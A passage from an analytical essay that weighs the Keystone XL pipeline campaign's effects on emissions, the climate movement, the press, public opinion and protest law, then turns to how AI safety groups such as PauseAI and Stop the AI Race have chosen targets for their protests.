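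Yet the groups continued to support the rules. NRDC, which had written the plan Chait admired, was also publicising a letter against the pipeline from more than 100 scientists and economists in April 2014. Campaigners for the February 2013 rally asked Obama both to set strong power-plant standards and to reject the pipeline, in a passage reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will shale stop the Keystone XL pipeline?*. When the EPA proposed its rule in 2014, it received more than four million public comments, somewhat more than the State Department had received on Keystone XL that year. These comments show that the pipeline had not used up people's willingness to help, although commenting takes a minute and does not show that they would have gone to jail for the rule.

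Grunwald (2013), a Time journalist, thought power-plant rules would do more good than rejecting Keystone XL, but he pointed out that Obama could do both. In his Georgetown speech, Obama set a climate test for the pipeline and also ordered the EPA to write the rules. He announced the final version in August 2015, three months before he rejected the pipeline.

The rules then failed for a reason unrelated to the pipeline. About half the states sued, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the rules by five votes to four, and they never took effect. American power plants still met the rules' 2030 emissions target about a decade early, mostly because cheap gas and renewables replaced coal. Chait could not have known this in 2013, when he described the plan as "far from certain", so it does not prove that he chose badly. But the rules, which were expected to have a much larger effect than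 blocking the pipeline, had little direct effect.

Joseph Romm, a climate blogger and former Energy Department official, argued in Resilience's *Jonathan Chait Is Wrong* (2013) that Republican governors would fight the rules for years and that environmentalists would need a vibrant grassroots movement to defend them. He was right about the resistance, but the movement was not much use against it because five unelected judges made the decision.

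The campaign probably did not divert much support from the power-plant rules. It may have diverted some money and staff time, but nobody has measured how much. Lemieux seems roughly right that for the volunteers of 2011, the choice was between Keystone XL and nothing.

### Jamaica and the light bulbs

Michael Levi, the energy specialist who later disputed the Stockholm estimate, thought activists should concentrate on reducing demand for oil. He reasoned that oil sands development would fade by itself if the world used less oil, and that the climate would be in trouble with or without Keystone XL if demand kept growing. Romm objected that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss any single source of carbon.

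Levi, in *Missing The Big Picture on Keystone XL*, answered with a thought experiment. Suppose that Jamaica is considering eliminating its greenhouse gas emissions, that Obama has the final word, and that nearly every major American environmental group makes this one of its top priorities. Levi wrote that somebody would surely be justified in telling them to work on something bigger. Jamaica's total emissions were about the same as the extra emissions he expected from the pipeline, assuming that Canadian oil replaced oil from the Middle East. If the Canadian oil replaced nothing, which he thought unrealistic, the right comparison would be a country with slightly lower emissions than Belgium.

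The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that a source deserves a national campaign simply because it emits carbon. Political capital is limited, and campaigners who ignore the size of a source will waste it. But the thought experiment does not show that Obama should have approved the pipeline. If he could have eliminated Jamaica's emissions with a signature, at a reasonable cost, he should have signed. Almost any single measure looks small beside the whole problem. Even the power-plant rules Chait favored would have cut world emissions by 1 percent at most, so Romm was right that a small effect is not, by itself, a reason to reject a measure.

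Levi also argued that even a large quantity of carbon is not a sufficient reason to block something, because its costs have to be compared with its benefits. He had told a New York Times columnist that the lights in his house also increased emissions. Romm said that this might be the lamest analogy in the field's history, and Levi used the phrase as the title of his reply, *The Lamest Analogy In The History Of Energy And Climate*. He calculated that lighting American homes produced 137 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2008, while replacing ordinary oil with 900,000 barrels a day from the oil sands would add about 20 million at most. Yet nobody proposes to ban lighting, because its benefits obviously exceed the harm.

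He thought the comparison went against the campaign. His own report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Canadian Oil Sands* (2009), concluded that for the near future the economic and security value of expanding production would probably outweigh the climate damage. According to Scientific American's *Will Canada's Tar Sands Destroy the Global Climate?*, the report estimated that a carbon price of $50 a tonne would add only $5.53 to the cost of producing a barrel. Most oil sands producers could have paid that and kept producing. A government that wanted to cut emissions for less than $50 a tonne would therefore have found most of the cuts elsewhere.

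The cost of cutting emissions by blocking oil supply depends heavily on how much of the blocked oil other producers replace. Suppose, for illustration, that Canada loses $20 of profit on each barrel that stays in the ground. If this reduces world emissions by 350 kilograms, as Prest and colleagues later estimated, the cost is about $57 per tonne avoided. If other producers replace the barrel completely, the saving is at most about 90 kilograms on the State Department's figures, and the cost rises to at least about $220. In 2013 the US government valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at a little under $40, so blocking the oil would have cost more than the damage it avoided in either case. A decade later the EPA used $190, which is well above the $57 cost but still below $220. Part of the difference between the two official damage figures reflects a value judgment about how much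 weight to give to people in the future.

In Grist's *Supply, demand, and activism*, Roberts accepted Levi's main point that the biggest cuts come from reducing demand, through carbon pricing, efficiency and clean energy. But Congress was not going to pass a carbon price. Activists who hindered the dirtiest fuels would raise their cost a little, which he described as a crude and inefficient substitute that could buy time until Congress acted. This is a fair defence of a second-best policy, because inefficiency is a weaker objection to blocking a pipeline when no efficient policy is available.

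### Precedent and lock-in

Even if the pipeline's own emissions were modest, a refusal might still have mattered through its effect on later decisions. McKibben argued in Outside magazine that a refusal would make Obama the first world leader to say, "Here's a big project I'm not going to approve because of the climate," and he hoped this would help revive the international climate talks. Roberts, quoted in *David Roberts on Keystone* (2015), wanted the default answer to new fossil fuel projects to change from yes to no. The Nation's *4 Reasons Keystone Really Matters* described investors as waiting for a signal about whether the oil sands had a long-term future.

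Governments still generally approved fossil fuel projects after Obama rejected Keystone XL. In November 2016, a year after his decision, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, rejected the Northern Gateway pipeline but approved the Trans Mountain expansion and the replacement of Line 3 on the same day. President Biden, who cancelled Keystone XL, let Line 3 open and approved a large oil project in Alaska in 2023, though he also paused new permits for gas exports in January 2024. Companies had hardly slowed down during the campaign. ZNetwork's *Keystone Rejected, Big Carbon Undaunted* quotes the head of an American pipeline association boasting that the industry had built "the equivalent of 10 Keystones" while people debated this one.

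The claim about investors has more support, since South Bow is still asking for more durable permits a decade later. But investors seem to have learned mainly that a new president can cancel a permit, which also worries wind farm developers.

The lock-in argument is that once a company has paid for a pipeline, it will keep using it as long as each barrel earns more than it costs to pump, even if the company would never build the same pipeline again. David Keith, a Harvard climate scientist from Alberta, wrote in *Dirty Distraction* (2011), an article for MIT Technology Review, that Keystone XL was a "far from obvious focus" for the movement's limited resources. But he still hoped that Obama would refuse the permit, because he saw a strategic case for blocking huge capital investments. He expected unconventional oil to hold down prices and make it harder for electric cars to compete.

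Levi could not see how one more pipeline would lock Americans into using oil for longer. The United States already produced nearly ten million barrels of oil a day, and other pipelines already brought in crude from the oil sands.

The general claim about sunk costs is sound, and the survival of the Dakota Access Pipeline is a good example. But applying it to Keystone XL requires showing that refusing the permit prevented investment instead of moving it elsewhere. Trans Mountain and Line 3 are also built to last for decades. The lock-in argument therefore strengthens the case against Keystone XL only to the extent that the pipeline would have caused new mines and wells to open.

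### "Game over"

Critics also accused the campaign of damaging its own credibility. Hansen's "game over" warning was about the whole Alberta deposit. Andrew Leach estimated that developing it all would take until the year 3316, according to *Sciences, Publics, Politics* in Issues in Science and Technology. Chait said activists had built their strategy on "a rickety factual premise". Levi wrote in *Keystone, Science, and Politics* that almost no scientist except Hansen would come close to endorsing the phrase "game over".

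In *Confused Thinking on Keystone XL*, Levi also pointed out that opponents claimed the pipeline would greatly increase emissions but hardly affect the price of oil. Extra oil raises consumption by lowering the price, so he thought it almost impossible for both claims to be true. He was right about the mechanism but slightly overstated the conflict, because a price drop that drivers would barely notice can raise emissions by an amount that climate campaigners could reasonably care about. In the Stockholm researchers' original calculation, the price falls by less than 3 percent and emissions rise by about 100 million tonnes.

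Roberts gave the most careful defence of activists' language in a Grist article of February 2012. "No one should say false things," he wrote, but he argued that a claim can leave out qualifications without being a lie. For example, people say that a relative got lung cancer from smoking, although strictly smoking only raised the odds. He asked analysts to interpret activists' claims just as charitably.

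Hansen's phrase "game over" made Keystone XL seem hundreds of times more important than it was. The comparison with smoking does not excuse this, because blaming a death on cigarettes leaves out a probability but still gives a fair idea of how dangerous smoking is. The campaign's official letter was more careful and said that winning would not save the climate, but the organisers publicised Hansen's phrase widely.

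The harm done by the exaggeration is harder to find. Keith said that the extreme statements were "clearly not intellectually true" and that he was "completely against Keystone" anyway. Ken Caldeira, a climate researcher at the Carnegie Institution, expected the pipeline to have no detectable effect on the climate, but wanted Obama to signal a move away from fossil fuels. Neither let the exaggeration put him off the cause. It did give Chait something easy to criticize, and readers who trusted him may have trusted environmentalists less afterwards. The critics were right that the claims were overstated, but they did not show that this did much harm. Many people would object to misleading the public even if it did no other harm, and evidence of the campaign's success does not answer that objection.

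### Jobs and the building unions

When Obama refused the first permit in January 2012, the Los Angeles Times' *Activists wring blood from a Keystone* (2012) commented that he had given Republicans a new argument that his environmental policies destroyed jobs. Revkin had the same worry, and two Time journalists warned that the campaign might help elect a Republican president, who would do far more harm to the climate than the pipeline.

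Roberts replied a year later that Obama had won re-election fairly easily, and that Republicans would call anything he did anti-jobs. He was right about 2012, but the issue may still have hurt Democrats, because most voters favoured the pipeline. Roberts himself cited a Gallup poll in which majorities of both parties wanted it approved. He thought intensity of opinion mattered more than breadth, and that ten activists in the street were worth more than a hundred people ticking "yes" in a survey. This is plausible as a description of how politics works. The columnist Charles Lane, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, complained instead that progressives who claimed to believe in majority rule were prepared to sacrifice it to stop a pipeline.

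The campaign did divide environmental groups from building unions. In January 2012 the Laborers' International Union, whose members would have helped to build the line, left the BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership between unions and environmental groups, because some of its partners opposed Keystone XL. Organised labour was itself divided, as two transport workers' unions had come out against the pipeline the year before. The split was not permanent. The Laborers endorsed Biden in 2020, after he had promised to cancel the permit, and then criticised him when he cancelled it.

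Levi's concern was broader than unions. He told Mother Jones that people in struggling communities often look to energy projects for work, and he feared a "hollowing out of the middle on climate change". In *Can the Keystone XL Coalition Stop Climate Change?*, written the day after the November 2011 delay, he argued that the protesters had copied the Tea Party, the conservative movement that had been effective at stopping things. Blocking action in Washington is easier than passing a law, which he said would take 60 votes in the Senate. Environmentalists would need support from businesses and some Republicans to pass one, but they were insulting the banks and oil companies that had recently worked with them.

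Levi turned out to be wrong that a climate law would need 60 Senate votes. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. But they needed every one of their own senators, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, and he obtained concessions for oil and gas. Three years later a Republican Congress repealed much of the law, also by a simple majority. Levi's worry about the political middle was therefore still reasonable. Nobody has shown that Keystone XL caused the polarisation, which was already severe when the climate bill failed in 2010. How many construction jobs a movement may fairly ask other people to give up is a separate, moral question.

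### What happens when the keystone is gone

Some of the sharpest criticism came from activists who thought the campaign was too moderate. In Waging Nonviolence's *Climate movement's pipeline preoccupation* (2013), Rising Tide North America, a network of grassroots direct-action groups, compared the pipeline to the keystone that holds an arch together. The group argued that the movement might collapse once Obama made his decision, whichever way he decided. In the full article, which Common Dreams also published, it concluded that a climate movement should have "no singular solution, campaign, project, or decision maker".

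The members thought the "game over" slogan made this danger worse. New activists might believe the climate was lost and go home if Obama approved the pipeline, or think the problem was solved if he rejected it. The slogan also set communities against each other by ranking one project above others. Rising Tide asked why anyone should care more about Keystone XL than about Flanagan South, an Enbridge pipeline from Illinois to Oklahoma. That line opened in 2014 after far less protest and formed part of a second route for Alberta's oil to Texas.

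Rising Tide's complaint about ranking projects was partly a value judgment. The group believed that every community facing a mine or a pipeline had an equal claim to the movement's support, and the Texas landowners whom the national groups left behind would probably have agreed. But a campaign that opposes every project equally cannot concentrate its people on one decision, which is how the Keystone XL permit came to Obama's attention. Rising Tide's alternative, direct action by local groups everywhere, had not stopped the pipeline's southern leg.

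Their warning against relying on a sympathetic president was better founded, since the next president undid Obama's refusal within 16 months. Whether the movement would collapse can be checked by looking at what the people who had joined because of Keystone XL did after November 2015.

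## Did the fight build the climate movement?

The movement survived Obama's decision, although Rising Tide had feared it would collapse. 350.org's income kept growing for several years. Within six months of the refusal, people who had trained to block Keystone XL in South Dakota were camping beside the Missouri River to stop the Dakota Access Pipeline. But the movement might have grown without the Keystone XL campaign, and the campaign's supporters claimed much more than the movement's survival.

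A Grist article soon after the refusal credited the Keystone XL fight with giving climate activists a clearer focus, a wider mix of people, training, more nerve with Democrats, political influence and better press coverage. The writer concluded that the movement's new energy would not have existed without the pipeline. All three campaigners quoted worked for groups that had fought the oil sands, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

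### Money and crowds

350.org was small before the White House sit-ins. It received $1.4 million in contributions in the year to September 2010, according to the tax filings reproduced in Siviq's *350Org*. Contributions rose to $3.0 million the next year and $3.6 million in 2012. Income reached about $6.7 million in 2013, dipped in 2014, and rose to $11.3 million in the year to September 2015, eight times the contributions received in 2010.

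The pipeline campaign explains only part of this growth. The sit-ins began just six weeks before the end of the 2011 financial year, and 350.org had merged with another climate group, 1Sky, that spring. Much of the first doubling therefore probably had other causes. By 2015 the group was also campaigning on coal in Australia and fracking in Brazil, and the filings do not break down donations by campaign. After the refusal, income rose to $19.2 million in 2018 and $25.2 million in 2020, but Trump's presidency gave people a new reason to donate. In 2023 and 2024 the group spent more than it received.

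350.org had no formal members, so crowd sizes are the closest substitute for a membership count. More than 10,000 people surrounded the White House in November 2011. A year later, 3,500 came to a rally that 350.org organised in ten days, and in February 2013 an estimated 50,000 filled part of the National Mall. *2014 Annual Report* (Anderson, 2015) put the crowd at the People's Climate March in New York in September 2014 at 400,000.

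350.org helped to organise that march, and opponents of the pipeline joined it. But the march was about climate change in general, and the organisers timed it for a United Nations summit two days later. The 2014 crowd is good evidence that 350.org and its partners had become much better at getting people to march, but weaker evidence that those people came because of Keystone XL.

In 2016 Kleeb expanded Bold Nebraska into the Bold Alliance, with groups in Iowa, Oklahoma and Louisiana, to work with landowners who faced other pipelines. That December she became chair of the Nebraska Democratic Party. The expansion probably resulted from the Keystone XL fight, which had made her group known outside the state.

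The evidence that established groups changed their tactics is weaker. The Sierra Club allowed civil disobedience in 2013, but only for one protest. Kenny Bruno, a campaigner against the oil sands, told Grist that the large organisations had come to respect civil disobedience more. He may well be right, but one authorised protest is not enough to show a lasting change.

### From the pipeline to the campuses

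In the autumn of 2012 McKibben toured 22 American cities and called on universities, churches and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. 350.org's *2012 Annual Report* (2013) counted divestment campaigns on more than 340 campuses. By the end of 2014 there were nearly 450, and 181 institutions and local governments had promised to divest. Those 181 held over $50 billion in assets, only a small part of it in fossil fuel shares.

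350.org and its spokesman, Bill McKibben, had led the national fight against the pipeline before they campaigned for divestment, so some carry-over seems certain. But 350.org said the groundwork for divestment came from its campaign against government fossil fuel subsidies earlier in 2012. It had taken up subsidies partly because of the political money behind Keystone XL, and partly because it thought nobody could fight climate change "pipeline by pipeline". Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania had also started their own divestment campaign before McKibben's tour. Divestment plausibly spread faster because of Keystone XL, but it also had other roots.

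The best-known academic study of McKibben's influence is about divestment, not the pipeline. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) used software to analyse about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published between 2011 and 2015. They mapped which people and ideas the articles connected, and measured how close each idea was to the centre of the debate. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, the scores for traditionally liberal climate issues rose by 97 percent on average, and the score for a carbon tax by 134 percent.

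Schifeling and Hoffman attributed the change to a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand makes more moderate ones look reasonable. A carbon tax seemed mild beside a call to treat oil companies as public enemies. They found no such benefit from Naomi Klein's more sweeping attack on capitalism, so a demand can apparently be too radical to help.

Their results do not show that Keystone XL changed the debate. Their article in The Conversation, *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, contrasts divestment with campaigns against specific targets, such as shutting down a pipeline. The study also has no comparison group. Obama announced his power-plant rules during the same years, which would have brought carbon policy into the news even without McKibben. And a change in newspaper coverage may not change readers' views. In survey experiments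 with about 3,900 people in the United States, India and South Africa, learning about divestment did almost nothing to increase support for climate policy.

The Sunrise Movement, the youth group that helped make the Green New Deal famous in 2018, has a less direct link to the pipeline fight. Several of its founders had run divestment campaigns as students, but they started Sunrise in 2017, just after Trump took office, when young people who cared about the climate had plenty of other reasons to organise.

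In *Keystone Cancellation Is a Hard-Won Victory for a Social Movement* (2021), the sociologist David Meyer argued that organisers used the pipeline, among many other issues, to mobilise people against Trump, and that this made climate action good politics for most Democrats. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could then introduce the Green New Deal with a senior senator. Meyer's account is reasonable as history, but he did not try to separate the effect of Keystone XL from that of the other issues. A direct link between the pipeline and Sunrise remains unsupported.

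### Standing Rock

The link to the Dakota Access protests is much stronger, because specific people brought skills from one fight to the other. In 2013 and 2014 Owe Aku, a Lakota organisation, ran training sessions in nonviolent direct action along the Keystone XL route, with help from Joye Braun of the Cheyenne River Sioux. When people at the Standing Rock reservation asked for help against Dakota Access, Braun contacted the young people who had been training for Keystone XL, and in April 2016 she was among the first to arrive, Commons Library reported.

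The Standing Rock camps also had a model in the Keystone XL fight. Paula Antoine, an official of the Rosebud Sioux Tribe, had helped set up a "spirit camp" near Ideal, South Dakota, where opponents of the pipeline could gather and organise. Two more followed elsewhere in the state. Shortly after Obama refused the permit, Antoine went north to meet elders at Standing Rock who wanted a camp of their own, according to Type Investigations. Thousands of people eventually joined that camp.

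These accounts come largely from participants, but they include names, places and dates, and are consistent with one another. There is good evidence that the Keystone XL campaign supplied organisers and methods to Standing Rock. It is less clear whether the protest would have happened without them, because the pipeline there threatened the tribe's water and Lakota activists had a tradition of protest much older than either project. Debra White Plume, who founded Owe Aku, had taken part in the occupation of Wounded Knee in 1973.

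Standing Rock also shows that a movement can pass on its skills and still lose. The Obama administration stopped Dakota Access in December 2016, but Trump reversed the decision within weeks and oil was flowing by summer.

### Later pipelines

A 350.org spokesman told Grist that activists who had trained for Keystone XL protests later trained the people arrested outside John Kerry's house in August 2015. Those arrested were protesting against an expansion of the Clipper pipeline. The State Department approved the expansion in 2017.

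An article in The Conversation partly credits "blockadia", a name for blockades and other confrontational protests against fossil fuel projects, with ending the Northern Gateway pipeline. But First Nations in British Columbia were organising against that pipeline before the White House sit-ins, and the pipeline lost its approval in 2016 because a court found that the government had not consulted them properly. The Keystone XL and Northern Gateway campaigns may have influenced each other, but the article does not test this.

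The clearest link between the Keystone XL campaign and a later cancellation is a lawsuit. In April 2020, Judge Morris ruled against the general permit for water crossings in a case brought by the Bold Alliance, the Sierra Club, NRDC and others. On 5 July, two energy companies cancelled the Atlantic Coast Pipeline, a gas line from West Virginia to North Carolina, and gave that ruling as one of their reasons. The Supreme Court exempted other pipelines from the ruling the next day. Earlier lawsuits had put the gas line years behind schedule and far over budget, so the Keystone XL case was only part of the cause.

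The campaign helped spread methods of delaying pipelines, but it did not find a reliable way to stop them. Trans Mountain, Line 3 and Dakota Access all opened despite blockades and court cases. Delay can end a project, but it only makes some projects more expensive.

### What the press covered

Journalists were slow to treat the pipeline as a climate story. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, examined six major print outlets and the main television networks from August to December 2011. Fong and Fitzsimmons reported in *STUDY* that jobs came up in about two-thirds of print and broadcast coverage, while only 29 percent of print coverage mentioned the protests. Climate change appeared in 9 percent of television coverage and 34 percent of print coverage.

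Media Matters repeated the exercise for the five months after the 2012 election. Fitzsimmons (2013), in *STUDY*, found that climate change now came up in 38 percent of television coverage and 57 percent of print coverage. She linked much of the recent coverage to concerns voiced at the February rally. TransCanada's new route had also weakened the argument about the Sand Hills, which left more room for climate change in the debate. The shift is well supported, and the protests probably caused a good deal of it. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of the people television networks quoted or hosted on the subject were scientists.

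It is much less clear that the campaign increased coverage of climate change overall. Coverage fell in 2011, the year of the arrests, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Climate coverage crashes*. In 2013 The Daily Climate, a news website, counted about 24,000 stories, 30 percent more than the year before. But most of the increase came from energy stories, and the number of stories containing the word "pipeline" or "fracking" more than doubled.

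Two academics counted only stories that used the words "climate change" or "global warming" and found no such boom. Max Boykoff found fewer of these stories in the leading American newspapers. Robert Brulle found 30 on television news up to the end of November, one more than in 2012. Columbia Journalism Review reported that when he added "pipeline" and "fracking" to his search, he found four more stories, none of which mentioned climate change.

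The answer depends on what counts as a climate story, as Hope (2014) explained in *The pitfalls of analysing media coverage of climate change, in three graphs*. A strict search can miss an article about McKibben's struggle with the White House, while a loose one can include an article about an oil spill. Claims that Keystone XL revived climate reporting as a whole rely on the loose definition.

### What the public thought

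Polls from the campaign's busiest years found very little change in public opinion. Rasmussen Reports' *60% Favor Building Keystone XL Pipeline* reported the views of likely voters two weeks after protesters surrounded the White House. *More Evidence of the Keystone XL Consensus* (Green, 2012) publicised a National Journal poll for the oil industry. Pew Research Center's *Keystone XL Pipeline Divides Democrats* (2014) and *Public divided over Keystone XL, Dakota pipelines; Democrats turn decisively against Keystone* cover the later years.

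| Date | Source | All in favour | All against | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Rasmussen Reports | 60% | 24% | – |
| Early 2012 | Green | 64% | – | 51% |
| March 2013 | Pew Research Center | – | – | 54%* |
| March 2014 | Pew Research Center | 61% | 27% | 49% |
| November 2014 | Pew Research Center | 59% | – | 44%* |
| February 2017 | Pew Research Center | 42% | 48% | 17%* |

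*Includes independents who lean Democratic.

Many of these opinions were weakly held. iMediaEthics' *Manufacturing Public Opinion on the XL Pipeline* criticized one poll that found 67 percent support after describing the pipeline to people and giving them no "don't know" option. Following the news about the pipeline did not turn people against it. Mendes's *Americans Favor Keystone XL Pipeline* reports that in a March 2012 Gallup poll, those who followed the news very closely favored government approval by 78 percent to 22. Republicans were more likely to follow it closely, which probably explains much of that result.

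Democratic support for the pipeline had started to fall by late 2014, but most of the drop came later. In 2015 Obama vetoed the bill to approve the pipeline, Hillary Clinton came out against it, and Obama refused the permit. Trump then backed the pipeline. Voters often follow their party's leaders, and in 2017 almost as many Democrats opposed Dakota Access (69 percent) as Keystone XL (74 percent), although Dakota Access had been a national issue for less than a year. The campaign probably did change Democratic opinion, mainly by changing the positions of Democratic politicians.

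350.org mainly tried to mobilize people who already agreed with it, rather than persuade the undecided. Luis Hestres, a communication researcher, interviewed key staff at two climate campaigns for his 2014 article *Preaching to the choir*. He found that they focused on like-minded people and used the internet to draw them into protests and other offline activity. This explains how a campaign could grow while national opinion stood still. The interviews are good evidence of what the staff intended, but they do not measure what the strategy achieved.

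Hestres also warned, in The Conversation's *The activists' playbook behind Obama's Keystone rejection*, that by making the pipeline so political, activists might have helped to turn climate change into a Democratic cause and opposition to climate policy into a test of loyalty for Republicans. The parties did move apart. In 2007, 47 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans told Pew that global warming should be a top priority. By 2017 the figures for climate change were 62 and 15 percent. Hestres's warning is plausible, but the polls cannot confirm it, because that decade also included the fight over the 2009 climate bill and the rise of the Tea Party, and Republican support for the pipeline itself hardly changed.

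The alliance of ranchers and tribes was politically useful, but it had organised a committed minority of the people along the route. *Politics, proximity and the pipeline* (Gravelle and Lachapelle, 2015) combined Pew surveys with the distance between each person's home and the proposed line. Party and ideology mattered most, but people who lived nearer were more likely to support the pipeline, and ideology made less difference to their views. The Washington Examiner's *New study finds growing Keystone support among liberals living near project* quoted the researchers calling this an "inverse NIMBY" ("not in my backyard") effect.

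### Surveillance and protest laws

The authorities were learning too. In February 2012 the FBI's Minneapolis office opened a counterterrorism assessment of Native groups that opposed Keystone XL. The next month about 75 people from the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota stopped a convoy carrying pipeline servicing equipment, and police arrested five of them for disorderly conduct. In its file on these groups, which Type Investigations and Grist obtained, the FBI compared them to "environmental extremists" and noted that a federal prosecutor had considered charging those arrested under a racketeering law that carries up to 20 years in prison. The FBI also acknowledged in the file that some of the groups' activity, such as attending public hearings, was constitutionally protected.

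The monitoring of protesters spread. The FBI's Houston office investigated the tree-sitters in Texas and recruited at least one informant. From late 2013, a State Department unit kept records on protests across the country, including candlelight vigils. In briefings to local police, TransCanada profiled individual organisers and encouraged the police to seek terrorism charges. Sabrina King, who organised against Keystone XL in South Dakota, called this "the direct line to Standing Rock", where police used tear gas and the pipeline company's security contractor infiltrated the protests. King was a participant, but government documents support her account of the early surveillance.

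After Standing Rock, states began to set harsher penalties for damaging pipelines and other "critical infrastructure". Oklahoma's 2017 law allowed up to ten years in prison, with much larger fines for organisations that conspired with the offenders. More than a dozen states adopted similar laws over the next few years. The laws were mostly a reaction to the Dakota Access protests, so the Keystone XL campaign was only indirectly responsible for them.

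South Dakota passed its 2019 law on "riot boosting" in direct response to the expected construction of Keystone XL. The law allowed the state to sue people who encouraged a riot, even if they were not there. A federal judge blocked the main provisions that September because they threatened free speech, and the state agreed not to enforce them. Some opponents of the pipeline faced more serious legal consequences than others. The students arrested at the White House in 2014 received small fines, while Native activists in South Dakota came under a counterterrorism inquiry.

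### Who would have become an activist anyway?

Much of the evidence that the campaign built a movement comes from people who worked on it, and their memories are not always reliable. Ordower wrote in *The Keystone XL Pipeline defeat offers a key reminder* that the State Department issued a favourable environmental statement in November 2011 despite the protests, and that this setback inspired activists to persist. The department actually issued the statement in August, and in November it announced the delay that the protesters had helped to win. Ordower was writing for 350.org's political arm in support of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and wanted to show that Democrats respond to pressure.

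Other events at the time may have helped the movement grow. The Occupy protests against inequality began in New York two weeks after the sit-ins ended, and Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of the city a year later. In its report for 2012, 350.org said that droughts and floods had helped convince the public that climate change was urgent. Climate activism also grew in countries the pipeline would not have crossed. The school strikes that brought millions of young people onto the streets in 2019 started in Sweden.

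A better test would compare people who took part with similar people who did not. The sociologist Doug McAdam did this for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. He traced the volunteers who went and the accepted applicants who dropped out, and found that those who went were more active in later movements. Police arrested far fewer people at the 2011 sit-ins than had pledged to join, so a researcher with the sign-up list could make a similar comparison. The people who stayed at home may have been less committed from the start. McAdam faced the same problem, but could partly adjust for it because he had the original applications.

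A second comparison could be between towns. If the campaign created activists, towns that sent many people to the sit-ins should later have had more divestment groups and sent more marchers to New York than towns that sent few but had similar politics, incomes and numbers of students. Without such evidence, Grist's claim that the movement's energy would not have existed without Keystone XL remains unsupported. More plausibly, the campaign brought some people into activism earlier and gave existing activists more practice and better contacts.

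## What targets have AI safety campaigns chosen?

AI safety campaigners want to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, which for many of them includes human extinction. Until about 2023, most people worried about this worked out of public view, as researchers in AI companies or advisers to governments. A few groups have since begun campaigning publicly. The best known is PauseAI, which wants to halt work on the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, until developers can make them safe. Two people came to its first British protest in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). About 1,000 marched in London in November 2026.

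AI safety campaigns have no equivalent of the Keystone XL permit to fight over, because an American company does not need federal permission to train a new AI model. Campaigners have therefore had to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask for, and they have tried executives, legislators, judges and local voters.

### Promises from companies

In 2024 Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had tested them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes how a company built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

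PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI (2025) asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who outside the company had tested each model and when. Google DeepMind could have agreed to all of this on its own without giving up much. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. A reader commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK*, a later review of the group's work by its British director, Joseph Miller, put the turnout at about 75.

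PauseAI UK's members also emailed their MPs, and in August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter with much the same demands. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. Miller points out that the institute did not get that model before its release, but got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The pressure may have helped, though Google could have planned to give early access anyway.

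PauseAI's target was mostly symbolic, with a small direct benefit. If Google had met every demand, outsiders would have known more about its tests, but Google could still have released whatever it liked. PauseAI described a moratorium as its "ultimate goal" and wanted to set a precedent while the risks were fairly low.

In September 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic in San Francisco for 30 days, according to Futurism. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, fasted outside Google DeepMind for a week. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he said that pressuring a company meant "coming every day, by actually being annoying".

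Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to support a conditional pause, in which each company agrees to stop if all the others do. In January 2026 Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to one. Stop The AI Race, which Trazzi later organised, pointed out that this had been the main demand of the September protest. But Hassabis spoke four months after the protest, and his statement was not a commitment to pause. Anthropic continued to develop frontier models.

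On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked all three chief executives to commit publicly to the same conditional pause. The group's event page lists 189 attendees, while a local television station counted "dozens" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which may be true whichever figure is used.

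An executive can accept the conditional demand without giving up any advantage over competitors. The demand also appeals to people who would not march against AI in general. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that it persuaded him to join a second march in July. But a promise from one executive would change nothing directly, because work would stop only if every major developer, including those in China, made the promise and could check that the others were keeping it.

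In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for government intervention in the pace of AI development. The federal government did not respond, so Trazzi announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city (*Michael Trazzi's quick takes*). Even if the city had agreed, the companies could have moved the work elsewhere. Only about two dozen people came to a Stop the AI Race rally on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a technology conference (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

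AI protesters have mostly avoided the mass arrests that made the Keystone XL sit-ins at the White House famous, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the group's public chat.

### State laws

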